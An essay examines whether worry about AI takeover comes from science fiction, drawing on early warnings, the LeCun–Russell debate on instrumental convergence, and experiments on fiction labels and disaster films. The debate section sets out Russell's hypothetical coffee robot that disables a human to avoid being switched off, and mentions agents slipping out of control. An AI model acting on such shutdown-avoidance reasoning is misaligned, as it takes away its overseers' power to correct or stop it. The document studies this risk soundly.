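People accused of borrowing their concern about AI from science fiction usually reply that the field's pioneers raised it long before Hollywood made it famous with films like *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984). The pioneers' texts mostly support this reply, but they also contain more fiction than its supporters usually mention.

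One of the most frequently cited early warnings about AI comes from Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. In 1951 he predicted that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. A timeline of early warnings in Muehlhauser (2012) ends the quotation there with an ellipsis. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on Turing, gives the rest of the sentence, in which he says that this would happen in the way Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* describes.

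Butler, however, had first published the idea outside fiction. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reproduces his letter to a New Zealand newspaper, in which he asked what creature would succeed humans as masters of the earth and called for "war to the death" against machines. Butler may not have meant the letter seriously, but the idea went from a newspaper to a novel and then to a mathematician, which doesn't fit the claim that the worry began as entertainment.

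Wilks quotes another warning Turing gave, in 1951. Turing thought people would feel greatly humbled even if they kept the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentions no novel here, but no extinction either.

The statistician I. J. Good warned that machines could exterminate humanity in a passage that doesn't mention any story. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is a lecture he gave at IBM the previous December, much of it about neurons, random networks and an early learning machine called the perceptron. The warning, which Stafforini reproduces in a collection of quotations, follows from a short argument. A capable enough machine could design a better one, which would set off an "explosion" of progress. This would lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the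 problem.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener used both kinds of material in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*. He started from programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. He inferred that a machine can act on a strategy its designer doesn't understand, and can do so too fast for anyone to intervene. He then imagined a learning machine that controlled nuclear weapons and had trained on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

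Wiener also cited Butler, the sorcerer's apprentice, and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. These tales illustrate how an agent can cause disaster by following an instruction literally. Wiener's checkers examples and his argument about speed do not depend on them.

The pioneers therefore didn't get the worry from the famous films, and at least Good and Wiener gave reasons that don't depend on stories. The early dates of their warnings add little further support. None of them had seen a modern AI system, so their arguments are better evidence about the present danger than their testimony is.

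### The danger of believing film-like threats too easily

Several writers who study risk worry about the opposite error, that a film can make a threat seem more probable than it is. In his essay on fictional evidence, Yudkowsky says that when he brings up very intelligent AI, people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They treat the film as a historical case, as if the war had happened on another planet. Viewers evidently didn't take the story for a prophecy, since nobody hid in a shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the war in the films. Yudkowsky admits to a similar lapse. When someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character didn't exist.

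His other complaint is that a film determines which possibilities people consider. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. Singling out a scenario as specific as AI keeping humans in capsules might take 100 bits, and anyone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped the first 98. Even a story with just ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about all ten.

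This criticism is fair when someone presents every detail of a catastrophe scenario as a forecast. But catastrophe can be much more probable overall than any one story about it. If there were 50 mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 0.1 percent chance, the total would be 5 percent. Under Yudkowsky's rule, *The Terminator* is also not evidence that AI won't attack humanity, just as it is not evidence that it will.

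Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), argues that if films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate dangers that make a good story and underestimate dull ones, and should correct for this. He calls it good-story bias. He suggests that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor, because it would be no fun to watch, though it may be much more probable than a war in which heroes defeat robots.

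A person who accepts Bostrom's argument should lower their estimate for exciting catastrophes and raise it for boring ones. Suppose someone gives 3 percent to a long war with robots and 1 percent to an AI disaster that is over before anyone notices. After the correction, the figures might be 1 percent and 4 percent, raising the total from 4 to 5 percent. Bostrom says only that the total may rise, and his argument is conditional, since he presents no measurements of how films affect people's estimates and calls the data on related biases ambiguous. Still, someone who says "it's a movie plot" usually makes only half of the correction, lowering their estimate for the robot war without raising it for the undramatic disaster.

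The security expert Bruce Schneier made a related argument about terrorism in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005). He objected that American officials were defending against specific plots, such as crop dusters spreading anthrax, instead of terrorism in general. Guarding the subway wastes money if the terrorists bomb a bus, and it may push them towards the bus. He preferred spending on investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the target is. His *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defines a movie-plot threat as "an overly specific attack scenario".

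Schneier also thought that vivid scenarios distort people's sense of the odds. In a column that Boing Boing (2009) quotes, he criticised asking science-fiction writers to invent terrorist attacks. He wrote that more imagination produces more movie-plot threats, which add to "overall fear and overestimation of the risks". If he is right, a detailed account of an AI takeover may leave some readers too worried, even if others laugh at it.

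But Schneier never argued that terrorism was unreal because people imagined it as movie plots. Applied to AI, his reasoning would favour measures that help against many kinds of failure over measures against one memorable story. The analogy is weaker on the size of the threat. Terrorists had already carried out attacks, so the general danger was not in dispute, whereas no AI has ever taken over a country and people disagree about the general danger itself.

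### Intelligence without a will to dominate

Some arguments that refer to films don't depend on them. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, open *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) with HAL and Skynet, but their argument against an AI takeover is about where motives come from.

Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but doesn't supply the goal. In their view, humans tend to confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as social and often violent primates. They note that orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and that female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Natural selection also gave animals a survival instinct, which they argue AI systems won't have unless somebody builds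 it in, so AI can serve whatever goals people choose. They worry more about AI weapons, lost jobs and failures in critical systems. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI risk resembles fiction.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of a public comment thread about the article, contains the main reply, which also doesn't rely on films. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in operation and gain power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* when it leaves the button alone and with probability 1 when it presses it. The best policy is therefore to press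 the button whenever *p* is above zero, even if the robot has no hatred, pride or survival instinct.

Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. In Russell's example, this gives the attack a chance *q* of failing and leaving the robot without its coffee, so the robot should press the button only if *q* is smaller than *p*. If the chance of being switched off is 1 percent and the chance of a failed attack is 5 percent, the robot does better to leave the human alone. But its good behaviour then depends on its weakness, and *q* would fall as the robot became more capable. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field and spare the humans. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

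LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He said they could add a penalty for harming people, change the objective when problems appeared, and build other machines to stop one that went wrong. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes. He also thought a subgoal such as staying switched on would drive behaviour much less than a built-in instinct. Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that there are too many exceptions to write into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

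LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his own point, because a competent company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun thought it showed that people notice such mistakes and correct them. They disagreed about whether correction would still work on a system much more capable than the people in charge of it.

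Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to human survival. The blogger TurnTrout thought the participants had missed the real question of how likely it is that seeking power would be an AI's best strategy, or that an AI would learn to seek it. Russell's example proves that a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour, which refutes the claim that a machine would need a built-in drive, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

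LeCun also said they were "arguing about the sex of angels" because they didn't have even the beginnings of a design for intelligent autonomous machines. That complaint was reasonable in 2019, but it is much weaker now that people use AI agents every day and sometimes lose control of them.

### Speculation without precedents

The artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that science fiction has influenced generations of engineers and made certain ideas attractive to them regardless of merit. He says stories about AI can supply metaphors and thought experiments, but not "valid foresights or technology assessments", because their authors write them as popular drama. This is a good reason not to cite a film in support of a forecast, but it doesn't show that a forecast based on something else is wrong.

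Grba's other objections don't depend on the link to fiction. One is that researchers have no precise definition of intelligence. Another is that superintelligence would be a unique event, so forecasters can't check their predictions against earlier cases. Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would develop the concept of domination by itself and make it its ultimate purpose. This last objection doesn't apply to Russell's robot, whose ultimate purpose is still to fetch coffee. Grba does accept one part of Russell's concern as plausible, which is that engineers may irreversibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems they can't adequately control.

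The lack of precedents is an equally serious problem for anyone who offers a precise probability of catastrophe and anyone who calls the probability negligible. Grba quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 2019 that without more insight into intelligence, such speculations "will remain in the realm of science fiction" and can't be a basis for policy. She uses "science fiction" to mean that the evidence is too weak, not that the idea resembles a film. A critic who uses the phrase this way has to show what evidence is missing, and someone who gives the warning can answer by providing it.

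## Whether a fiction label makes a story less persuasive

Resemblance to fiction may be weak evidence against a scenario, but people might still believe any text less once they regard it as fiction. Psychologists have tested this by giving people identical texts with different labels. None of the texts was about AI, but the results help to show the effect of a fiction label on its own, without a famous film or a strange setting.

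### The same murder as news, fiction and a dream

Green and Brock varied the label in all four of their experiments on absorption in stories. Three of them used "Murder at the Mall", a true story adapted from Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. In the first experiment, some students read it as a report from an Ohio newspaper, printed in narrow columns. Others read it as a short story from a literary magazine, with a note that any resemblance to real people was coincidental.

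The students then answered questions about beliefs the story implied, such as how often fatal stabbings happen at Ohio malls and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. On average, the fiction and news groups gave much the same answers. They were also about equally absorbed in the story and had similar opinions of its characters.

However, a third of the students could not correctly say afterwards which label they had seen, and a label can't influence someone who hasn't noticed it. Green and Brock printed the label on every page for their second experiment, but 25 of the 69 students still got it wrong. Results were mixed among the students who remembered the label. In the first experiment, those who remembered reading fiction thought violence was more common than those who remembered reading news did. In the second, those who remembered reading news held beliefs closer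 to the story on two of the four measures. Neither result is strong evidence, because the groups were small and people who remember a label may differ in other ways from people who forget it.

The third experiment, with 274 students, added a label further from reality. Some students were told that the murder was a doctor's dream, reported at a conference on the interpretation of dreams. The story was about as persuasive when labeled a dream as when labeled a newspaper report.

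Green and Brock addressed the memory problem in their fourth experiment, which used a gentler story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, who refuse to harm each other. Before reading, students had to mark whether the story was fiction or history, and then saw the correct answer. Afterwards, only 11 of 165 misidentified the label. Readers agreed with statements about loyalty and friendship more than people who had not read the story did (4.75 against 4.50 on a seven-point scale), and the label again had no significant effect. This is the best of the four tests because nearly everyone knew which label they had seen. But with about 80 readers per label, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points between labels, which would be a large part of the story's small 0.25-point effect.

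### Closer scrutiny of "fact"

A label can change how people read without changing how much they believe on average. Green, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact versus fiction labeling*, gave 392 students a speech that went against their views. They told some students that the speech came from an actual event and others that it was a dramatic creation. The speech contained either strong or weak arguments, so the researchers could measure how carefully students read it. The more carefully people read, the more convincing they should find strong arguments compared with weak ones.

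The results depended partly on how much a student enjoyed effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Students who enjoyed it scrutinised the speech under either label. The others scrutinised it when it was labelled as fact, but when it was labelled as fiction they did so only if the researchers had made the subject seem personally important. Overall, the speeches labelled as fact were no more persuasive than those labelled as fiction.

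If the same thing happens with AI scenarios, a fiction label would protect a badly reasoned scenario from some readers' criticism and make a well-reasoned one less persuasive. The two effects could cancel out when averaged. How far this applies to stories is uncertain, because the speech wasn't a story, and Green and Brock found no sign that people who enjoy thinking hard responded differently to "Murder at the Mall".

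### Fiction compared with a lie

Readers seem to trust fiction less than news, so a belief that the two are equally reliable probably doesn't explain these results. In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Malečkar (2012) asked 135 students what they expected from news stories, fiction and fake stories. The students expected fiction to be much less trustworthy than news, though more absorbing.

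The researchers then recruited 186 adults from a British online panel. Most read a shortened "Murder at the Mall" labelled as a news magazine article, a short story or a fake. Those given the "fake" label read that the author had claimed the story was true and later admitted it was a lie. The remaining 70 read an unrelated story by the same writer. In the table, the expectations come from the students and the other figures from the panel.

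| Label | Expected trustworthiness (1–5) | Expected absorption (1–5) | Reported absorption (1–7) | Belief that psychiatric patients are dangerous (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction | 4.15 | 3.50 | 4.41 | 4.79 |
| Fiction | 2.71 | 4.23 | 4.28 | 4.94 |
| Fake | 1.70 | 2.79 | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| Unrelated story | – | – | 4.06 | 3.90 |

Readers of all three versions thought psychiatric patients were more dangerous than readers of the unrelated story did. The effects of the fiction and non-fiction versions did not differ significantly. The version that readers knew from the start was a lie still had just over half the effect of the fiction version.

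Absorption may explain part of the gap in beliefs between the fiction and fake labels. People who read the "fake" were less absorbed, and when Appel and Malečkar adjusted for this, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.30 points. Readers may resist becoming absorbed in a story when they know its author tried to deceive people. The non-fiction label made the story more persuasive than the fake label did, but only among people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. They are presumably more likely to consider what the label implies about the story's reliability.

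There is some direct evidence that absorption affects beliefs. In Green and Brock's fourth experiment, some readers had to look for words too difficult for a nine- or ten-year-old. They became less absorbed than people who read normally, and their beliefs were less consistent with the story (4.65 against 4.86). But *Empowering Stories*, a later study of absorption, calls such experimental evidence sparse. Several researchers failed to change how absorbed people were, and others changed it without a matching effect on persuasion.

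Appel and Malečkar's result also leaves open the possibility that a fiction label makes a story less persuasive, because only 40 people read the fiction version and 36 the non-fiction version. A rough 95 percent interval, calculated from the group averages and spreads, runs from fiction being 0.3 points less persuasive to 0.6 points more persuasive. The non-fiction version raised belief by 0.9 points, so the data are consistent with a fiction label reducing the story's effect by a third. Earlier experiments make a large loss less likely, since two from 1999 that Appel and Malečkar cite also found fiction about as persuasive as non-fiction. But three of Green and Brock's four experiments used the same murder story, so the evidence comes from fewer stories than experiments.

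### What pooled studies add

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, cover a much wider range of stories. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found small positive effects on beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) analysed 77 experiments on film, television and radio with 24,380 participants. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations in the 63 experiments where the comparison group received no message or an unrelated one.

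The table shows both sets of results on the same scale. The correlations (*r*) come from Braddock and Dillard, and the conversion to standard deviations assumes groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard, *r* | The same in standard deviations | Rahmani and colleagues, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
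| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

These figures show that stories can persuade, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of fiction labels. Braddock and Dillard describe their results on fictionality as mixed. *Can stories change us?*, a summary of their work by the consultancy The Decision Lab, reports that non-fiction had a significant effect on beliefs but not attitudes, while fiction had a significant effect on attitudes but not beliefs. Both changed intentions about equally. The Decision Lab also cites a sceptical review by Dubourg and Baumard, who concluded that we should assume fiction doesn't affect beliefs until clearer evidence shows otherwise.

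The result for beliefs would discourage anyone who hopes to convince people of AI risk with a novel, but it compares different stories, which may also differ in subject, length and quality. One group of studies can also reach statistical significance while another with almost the same effect size falls just short. Experiments that change only the label avoid the differences between stories, so they are better evidence about the label. Rahmani and colleagues didn't analyse labels, but their material, much of it drama, did change beliefs, which is some evidence against the view that fiction can't.

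Other results in the meta-analyses matter to people who write AI scenarios. Effects were larger in laboratories (0.32) than in the field (0.11), where people are freer to ignore a story, and the interval for the field studies includes zero. Only four of the studies measured whether a story made people consider an issue more important, and the result was inconclusive. Most AI catastrophe scenarios are written texts, which Rahmani and colleagues left out. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a very small overall effect (*r* = 0.063) and no significant effect for print, although Braddock and Dillard found no difference between media.

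It is also unclear whether a story persuades better than a plain explanation. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons between narrative and non-narrative messages with equivalent content. Stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60. For beliefs alone, the estimated difference was almost zero. The researchers suggest that the main advantage of stories may be attracting a large and varied audience.

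### Whether people avoid fiction they disagree with

A fiction label could also put people off reading a text in the first place. Wimmer, Richter and colleagues studied this in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias* (2026), using texts sympathetic to refugees. They measured people's attitudes to refugees, then showed them summaries of a short story, a piece of journalism and a fact sheet and let them choose one to read. The researchers used one plot for the short story and another for the journalism, and swapped the two labels for half the participants.

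In two experiments, with 548 and 1,023 people, those who disliked the message about refugees were about as likely as others to choose fiction over journalism. Nearly nine in ten participants later remembered the label correctly, so inattention can't easily explain the result.

The result was different when people chose between a story and a fact sheet. In the first experiment, people with more negative attitudes were more likely to choose the fact sheet over either story. This pattern did not appear in the second experiment, but it held when the researchers pooled the two. In a third experiment, people who chose a true story said they did so more for the emotional experience than for comprehensive information, while people who chose the fact sheet said the opposite. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that people expect stories to stir their emotions and avoid this when they dislike the message.

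If stories about AI work the same way, telling a catastrophe as a story may put off some of the sceptics the author most wants to reach, and labelling it non-fiction won't prevent that. However, the effect was small, and attitudes to refugees depend more on sympathy and politics than on beliefs about what is technically possible.

### Carrying the results over to AI

Readers of "Murder at the Mall" already knew that people sometimes commit murder in public places, so they could still accept the story's general lesson after learning from the fiction label that this particular murder hadn't happened. Readers of an AI catastrophe scenario have to accept that something unprecedented could happen, and they have much less knowledge to draw on. If the story is their main reason for thinking it possible, learning that someone made it up may matter much more.

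The psychologists Mar and Oatley, whom Appel and Malečkar cite, argue that fiction mainly conveys knowledge about people and their relationships, not general facts about the world. On this view, a reader of a novel about AI might learn how officials behave in a crisis, but not whether software could take control of a power grid.

There is also evidence that fiction can change beliefs about facts. Green and Brock asked students to estimate how often stabbings happen, and the fiction label did not lower their estimates. They also cite a 1991 study by Gerrig and Prentice in which readers seemed to absorb false general claims from a story, including that mental illness is contagious. But such a claim may be easier to accept than one the whole plot depends on.

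Conspiracy fiction is a closer comparison because, like AI catastrophe stories, it makes extraordinary claims. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) found that exposure to conspiracy fiction did not persuade people. This may mean that extraordinary claims are hard to make believable through stories. But people may find a conspiracy implausible under any label, so the result doesn't show that the fiction label was the reason.

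Plausibility could explain why labels had so little effect. Green and Brock suggest that students who misreported the label may have judged whether the story seemed true instead of recalling what they had been told. The most common mistake was taking the fiction for fact, and the researchers had chosen "Murder at the Mall" because it was believable as either fact or fiction. They worried that people might accept realistic fiction but discount news that seems implausible. If they are right, removing the word "fiction" from an AI catastrophe scenario would do little good, because readers who find the events implausible would treat even a sober report as fiction.

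The labels also mean something different when the events lie in the future. Someone who labels a murder story as newspaper reporting is claiming that the murder happened, but nobody can honestly claim that about a future AI takeover. An author can at most call the scenario a forecast, which means only that the author thinks something like it could happen. A non-fiction label therefore adds less to a story about an AI takeover than to one about a murder. But readers might reasonably take a forecast more seriously than a novel, because a forecaster, unlike a novelist, risks being wrong in public.

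Some critics of AI warnings come closer to calling them fake than to calling them fiction. Philip Ball claims that the industry itself has imposed the story of human destruction, which suggests that people with an interest in the story are presenting it as true. In Appel and Malečkar's experiment, an admitted lie was less persuasive than openly labelled fiction. If that holds for AI, an author who openly calls a scenario fiction might be more persuasive than one suspected of passing off an invented scenario as fact.

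No known experiment changes only whether a story about AI catastrophe, or any other future risk, is labelled fact or fiction. The closest is *The As-If Machine* (2026), in which participants worked with an AI system to write personalised stories about how distant policy risks might affect their own lives. The researchers compared these stories with a ready-made vignette and found that the personal stories could make such risks feel closer, but they did not test labels. They also warn that adding specific details doesn't always make a story more credible, because a detail that is plausible in one setting may not fit another.

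A direct test could give three groups the same AI scenario, labeled as a researcher's forecast, a magazine short story or the outline of a film, and give a fourth group an unrelated text. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two labels, researchers would need about 390 people per label, roughly ten times as many as Appel and Malečkar had.

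## Science-fiction settings and disaster films

A story can strike readers as science fiction without any label, because it takes place on a space station or has a robot in it. Gavaler and Johnson (2017), in *The genre effect*, tested how such a setting affects people's reading. They took a story set in the present and made a second version by changing the words that established its setting. According to Fenton-Hathaway (2018), in *bad readers or bad sci fi*, about 150 volunteers each read a passage of some 1,000 words. In the science-fiction version a door became an airlock and a diner became a space station's mess hall, but the two texts were otherwise nearly identical.

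Each version came with or without sentences that spelled out the characters' feelings, such as a remark that a man was getting angry. According to OnFiction's *The Lowbrow Status of Science Fiction* (2018), readers understood the versions with these sentences better and thought them better literature, whatever the setting. Gavaler and Johnson had suspected the opposite, that fiction seems literary when it leaves readers to work out the characters' feelings.

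The science-fiction setting by itself led readers to judge the story lower in literary merit, do worse on questions about it, and make less effort to work out what the characters were thinking. In a summary quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *There must be something in books, something we can’t imagine* (2017), Gavaler adds that they also reported less absorption in the story and less empathy. In a second experiment in the same paper, science-fiction readers worked harder than the others to understand the story's world but understood it less well. They put as much effort into the plot as the others did, but understood that less well too.

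Gavaler thinks readers expected a simpler story, and that this expectation "overrode the actual qualities of the story itself". That would explain why they paid less attention to the characters, but it doesn't explain as well why they put more effort into the story's world. Most people can picture a diner without trying, but they have to imagine a mess hall in orbit, so the science-fiction text may have been harder to follow. Both explanations could be partly right.

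### One word in a better story

The second study, Gavaler and Johnson's *The literary genre effect* (2020), used two versions of a story that differed by only one word. In the opening line, given in The Independent's *Scientists behind ‘sci-fi makes you stupid’ study refute original research*, either "my daughter" or "my robot" is standing behind a bar, polishing a wine glass. Each of the 204 participants read one version, after an introduction that described the story as having either high or low literary merit.

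| Measure | 2017, many setting words changed | 2020, one word changed |
|---|---|---|
| Judged literary merit | Lower for science fiction | No difference |
| Comprehension | Lower for science fiction | No difference |
| Effort to understand the characters | Lower for science fiction | No difference |
| Effort to understand the plot | No difference | No difference |
| Effort to understand the story's world | Higher for science fiction | Higher for science fiction |

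This time, readers of the robot version who worked harder to imagine its world were more engaged, both intellectually and emotionally, and seem to have enjoyed it more. The Independent quotes Gavaler as saying that the first study had revealed little about science fiction in general, only about "non-literary sci-fi". He also said that readers had basically ignored the introduction, which is consistent with other experiments in which fiction labels had small effects.

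Better writing may not explain the difference. The second study used another story, but it also changed only one word instead of many, and a single robot in a bar may be too little to change how people read. The null results may also reflect the sample size. If half of the 204 people read each version, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

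Neither study measured whether readers believed a prediction. A reader can fully understand and admire a story and still think it will never happen. Comprehension still matters indirectly, because a catastrophe scenario is partly an argument made in steps, and a reader who loses track of the early steps has little reason to accept the conclusion.

### A disaster film about a real risk

Research on *The Day After Tomorrow* bears more directly on belief, because the film dramatised a risk that scientists were already warning about. In Roland Emmerich's 2004 film, global warming shuts down the Atlantic current that carries warm water north. A wave floods Manhattan, storms freeze people almost instantly, and a new ice age begins. Many climate scientists feared that the film would trivialise climate change so badly that the public would dismiss it, much as people who warn about AI worry about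 comparisons with *The Terminator*.

In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) checked the film's claims against the science of the time. They rated human-caused climate change as true and a shutdown of the current as contested but possible. They rated the sudden ice age as very improbable or false, and the temperature drops of 150 degrees Fahrenheit as false. Viewers therefore had to separate a real danger from an exaggerated version of it.

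Three research teams studied the audience. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues gave filmgoers in Norwich, England, nearly identical questionnaires before and after the film. Only 5 percent had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films, and about three quarters had liked the trailer. Reusswig and colleagues ran a similar survey in six German cities, where 36 percent of participants gave the climate as a reason for coming. Neither team had a control group that answered twice without seeing the film.

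In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz ran national surveys before and after the film's release and reported the results in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). He included extra viewers in the later survey so that he could compare them with people who hadn't seen the film. The American figures below come from *The Day After Tomorrow*, his later essay about the study.

| Study | Comparison | Concern or danger | Likelihood |
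|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues | 301 people, before and after | Concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 (scale of 1–5) | Expectation of experiencing climate change in one's own lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 (scale of 1–8) |
| Reusswig and colleagues | 1,118 people, before and after | "Extremely dangerous" for humanity: 56.1%, then 56.5% (no significant change) | Climate change "very probable": 41.8%, then 25.7% |
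| Leiserowitz | Non-viewers and viewers | Concerned about global warming: 72% of non-viewers, 83% of viewers | More intense weather likely within 50 years: 72% of non-viewers, over 80% of viewers |

The changes in Norwich were small, roughly 0.2 standard deviations for concern and 0.13 for likelihood. Concern didn't change for 61 percent of viewers, rose for 26 percent and fell for 12 percent.

The abstract of the Norwich paper describes the second result as a fall in belief in extreme events. But the question people answered both before and after the film was about experiencing climate change in their own lifetimes. They rated the likelihood of the sudden change shown in the film only afterwards, at 4.34 out of 8, close to the middle of the scale. Without an earlier rating, there is no way to tell whether the film made that event seem more or less likely.

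The German result is larger and easier to interpret. Of the 461 people who had called climate change "very probable", 230 moved down to "rather probable" after the film. But the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9 to 11 percent.

### Whether viewers dismissed it as fiction

Viewers in Norwich generally recognised the film as fiction. Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 of them a month later, and most thought the events could not happen. They objected mainly to how fast the events unfolded. One asked how anyone could freeze the world in a day, and said the poor explanation of the science made the film unbelievable. Another complained that they didn't know "where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had more impact if viewers had known how scientific it was. A third thought that if the same film had come from the BBC, with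 a regional accent on the voice-over, people would have wondered how serious the danger was.

Viewers can recognise a film as fiction and still accept some of what it shows. When Reusswig and colleagues asked German viewers how realistic the film was, 79 percent said that it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis. Another 11 percent thought it simply showed what scientists had found, and 10 percent called it pure fiction.

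The German team also compared these answers with what people said about climate change after the film:

| View of the film | Number of people | Climate change "very probable" | Climate change improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure fiction | 107 | 17% | 34% |
| Exaggerated, but with a scientific basis | 856 | 24% | 9% |
| Shows what science has found | 119 | 43% | 9% |

People who called the film pure fiction were much more likely to doubt climate change, but the doubt may have come first. Someone who already thought climate change improbable would naturally call a film about it fiction. This group is also too small to explain the overall drop. After the film, 247 people stopped calling climate change "very probable". At most 89 of them could have come from the "pure fiction" group, because the group's other 18 members still gave that answer afterwards. So most of the people who became less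 certain thought the film had some basis in science.

Reusswig and colleagues suggest that the film clashed with what people expected, though they call this idea highly speculative. German viewers thought of climate change as slow warming and were surprised to see a sudden ice age. They may have reasoned that if this was climate change, they were less sure it would happen. On this explanation, they became less sure of the general risk because the film showed an unlikely version of it, not because the warning came from a film.

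The film also changed which dangers came to mind. When viewers picked the most dangerous results of climate change, the share choosing cold waves rose by 20 percentage points and the share choosing rising seas by 11. Fewer people chose heat, drought or food shortages, which were more likely than an ice age but did not appear in the film. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that, at least in the first few minutes after viewing, films determine which possibilities people consider.

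The film's exaggeration did not seem to damage trust in other sources. About 62 percent of German viewers agreed at least partly, both before and after seeing it, that the media exaggerated the consequences of climate change. Many wrote that people should listen more to scientists, who are the film's heroes.

### How worry can rise while belief falls

In Norwich, average concern rose while the average estimate of likelihood fell. These results are consistent because concern also depends on how bad an event would be. Suppose that before the film, a viewer thinks serious climate change has a 60 percent chance of affecting them and rates the harm it would do at 5 out of 10. Afterward, they put the chance at 50 percent and the harm at 8. Chance multiplied by harm rises from 3 to 4, so more worry would be reasonable.

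The Norwich data could also mean that the film left viewers with a general unease about the environment that had little to do with its story. Viewers became more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, although the film was about neither. The evidence of increased worry was slightly stronger for species loss than for climate change. There was no significant rise in worry about terrorism, AIDS, poverty or genetically modified crops. These results are averages, so some viewers may have become more worried while others became more sceptical.

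The film didn't change how dangerous German viewers thought climate change was for humanity, but they came to see it as more dangerous for Germany. Some British viewers instead felt more distant from the problem. One said the film could make it seem "a million miles away", which Lowe and colleagues attributed partly to the American landmarks. A familiar setting might have helped, but neither study tested one.

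Any increase in worry may also be brief. Right after the film, 44 percent of the Norwich viewers said they would try to do more about climate change. A month later, people in the discussion groups said daily life had soon taken over, although one had started recycling more. The groups had only 11 participants, too few to show how common this was.

### Why American viewers believed more

Leiserowitz found that American viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause an ice age. He concludes that films can change beliefs on a large scale. The British and German results, which seem to show the opposite, came from different questions. The Americans answered questions about specific events in the film, while the Germans estimated the probability of climate change in general. A film could easily persuade people that an ice age is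 possible and make them less certain about climate change overall. Many Germans did learn about the possibility of an ice age from the film. When asked for an example of what they had learned, 19 percent of those who answered mentioned ocean circulation and 15 percent mentioned cold or an ice age.

Another weakness of the American comparison, which the other two avoid, is that people who chose to see a film about climate change may already have been more concerned about it. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, but people with the same age, income and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate, and may also differ in how they deal with threats. *Approaching climate change through fiction?* (Winkler and Appel, 2025) studies how people's ways of coping affect whether they prefer climate fiction or non-fiction.

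An experiment can avoid this problem because the researchers decide who reads what. *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) was the first such test of climate fiction, and used the short stories "The Tamarisk Hunter" and "In-Flight Entertainment". Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate* reports that reading either story strengthened the belief that global warming will cause more natural disasters and poverty. Readers also became more worried about global warming and more likely to think it would harm them personally. Absorption in the story and identification with its characters seemed to account for many of these effects.

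Fiction about a real risk can therefore raise both belief and worry. The German filmgoers may have responded differently because an instant ice age is easier to reject than a story close to what readers expect of climate change. But the studies also differ in medium, country and date, so this is only one possible reason.

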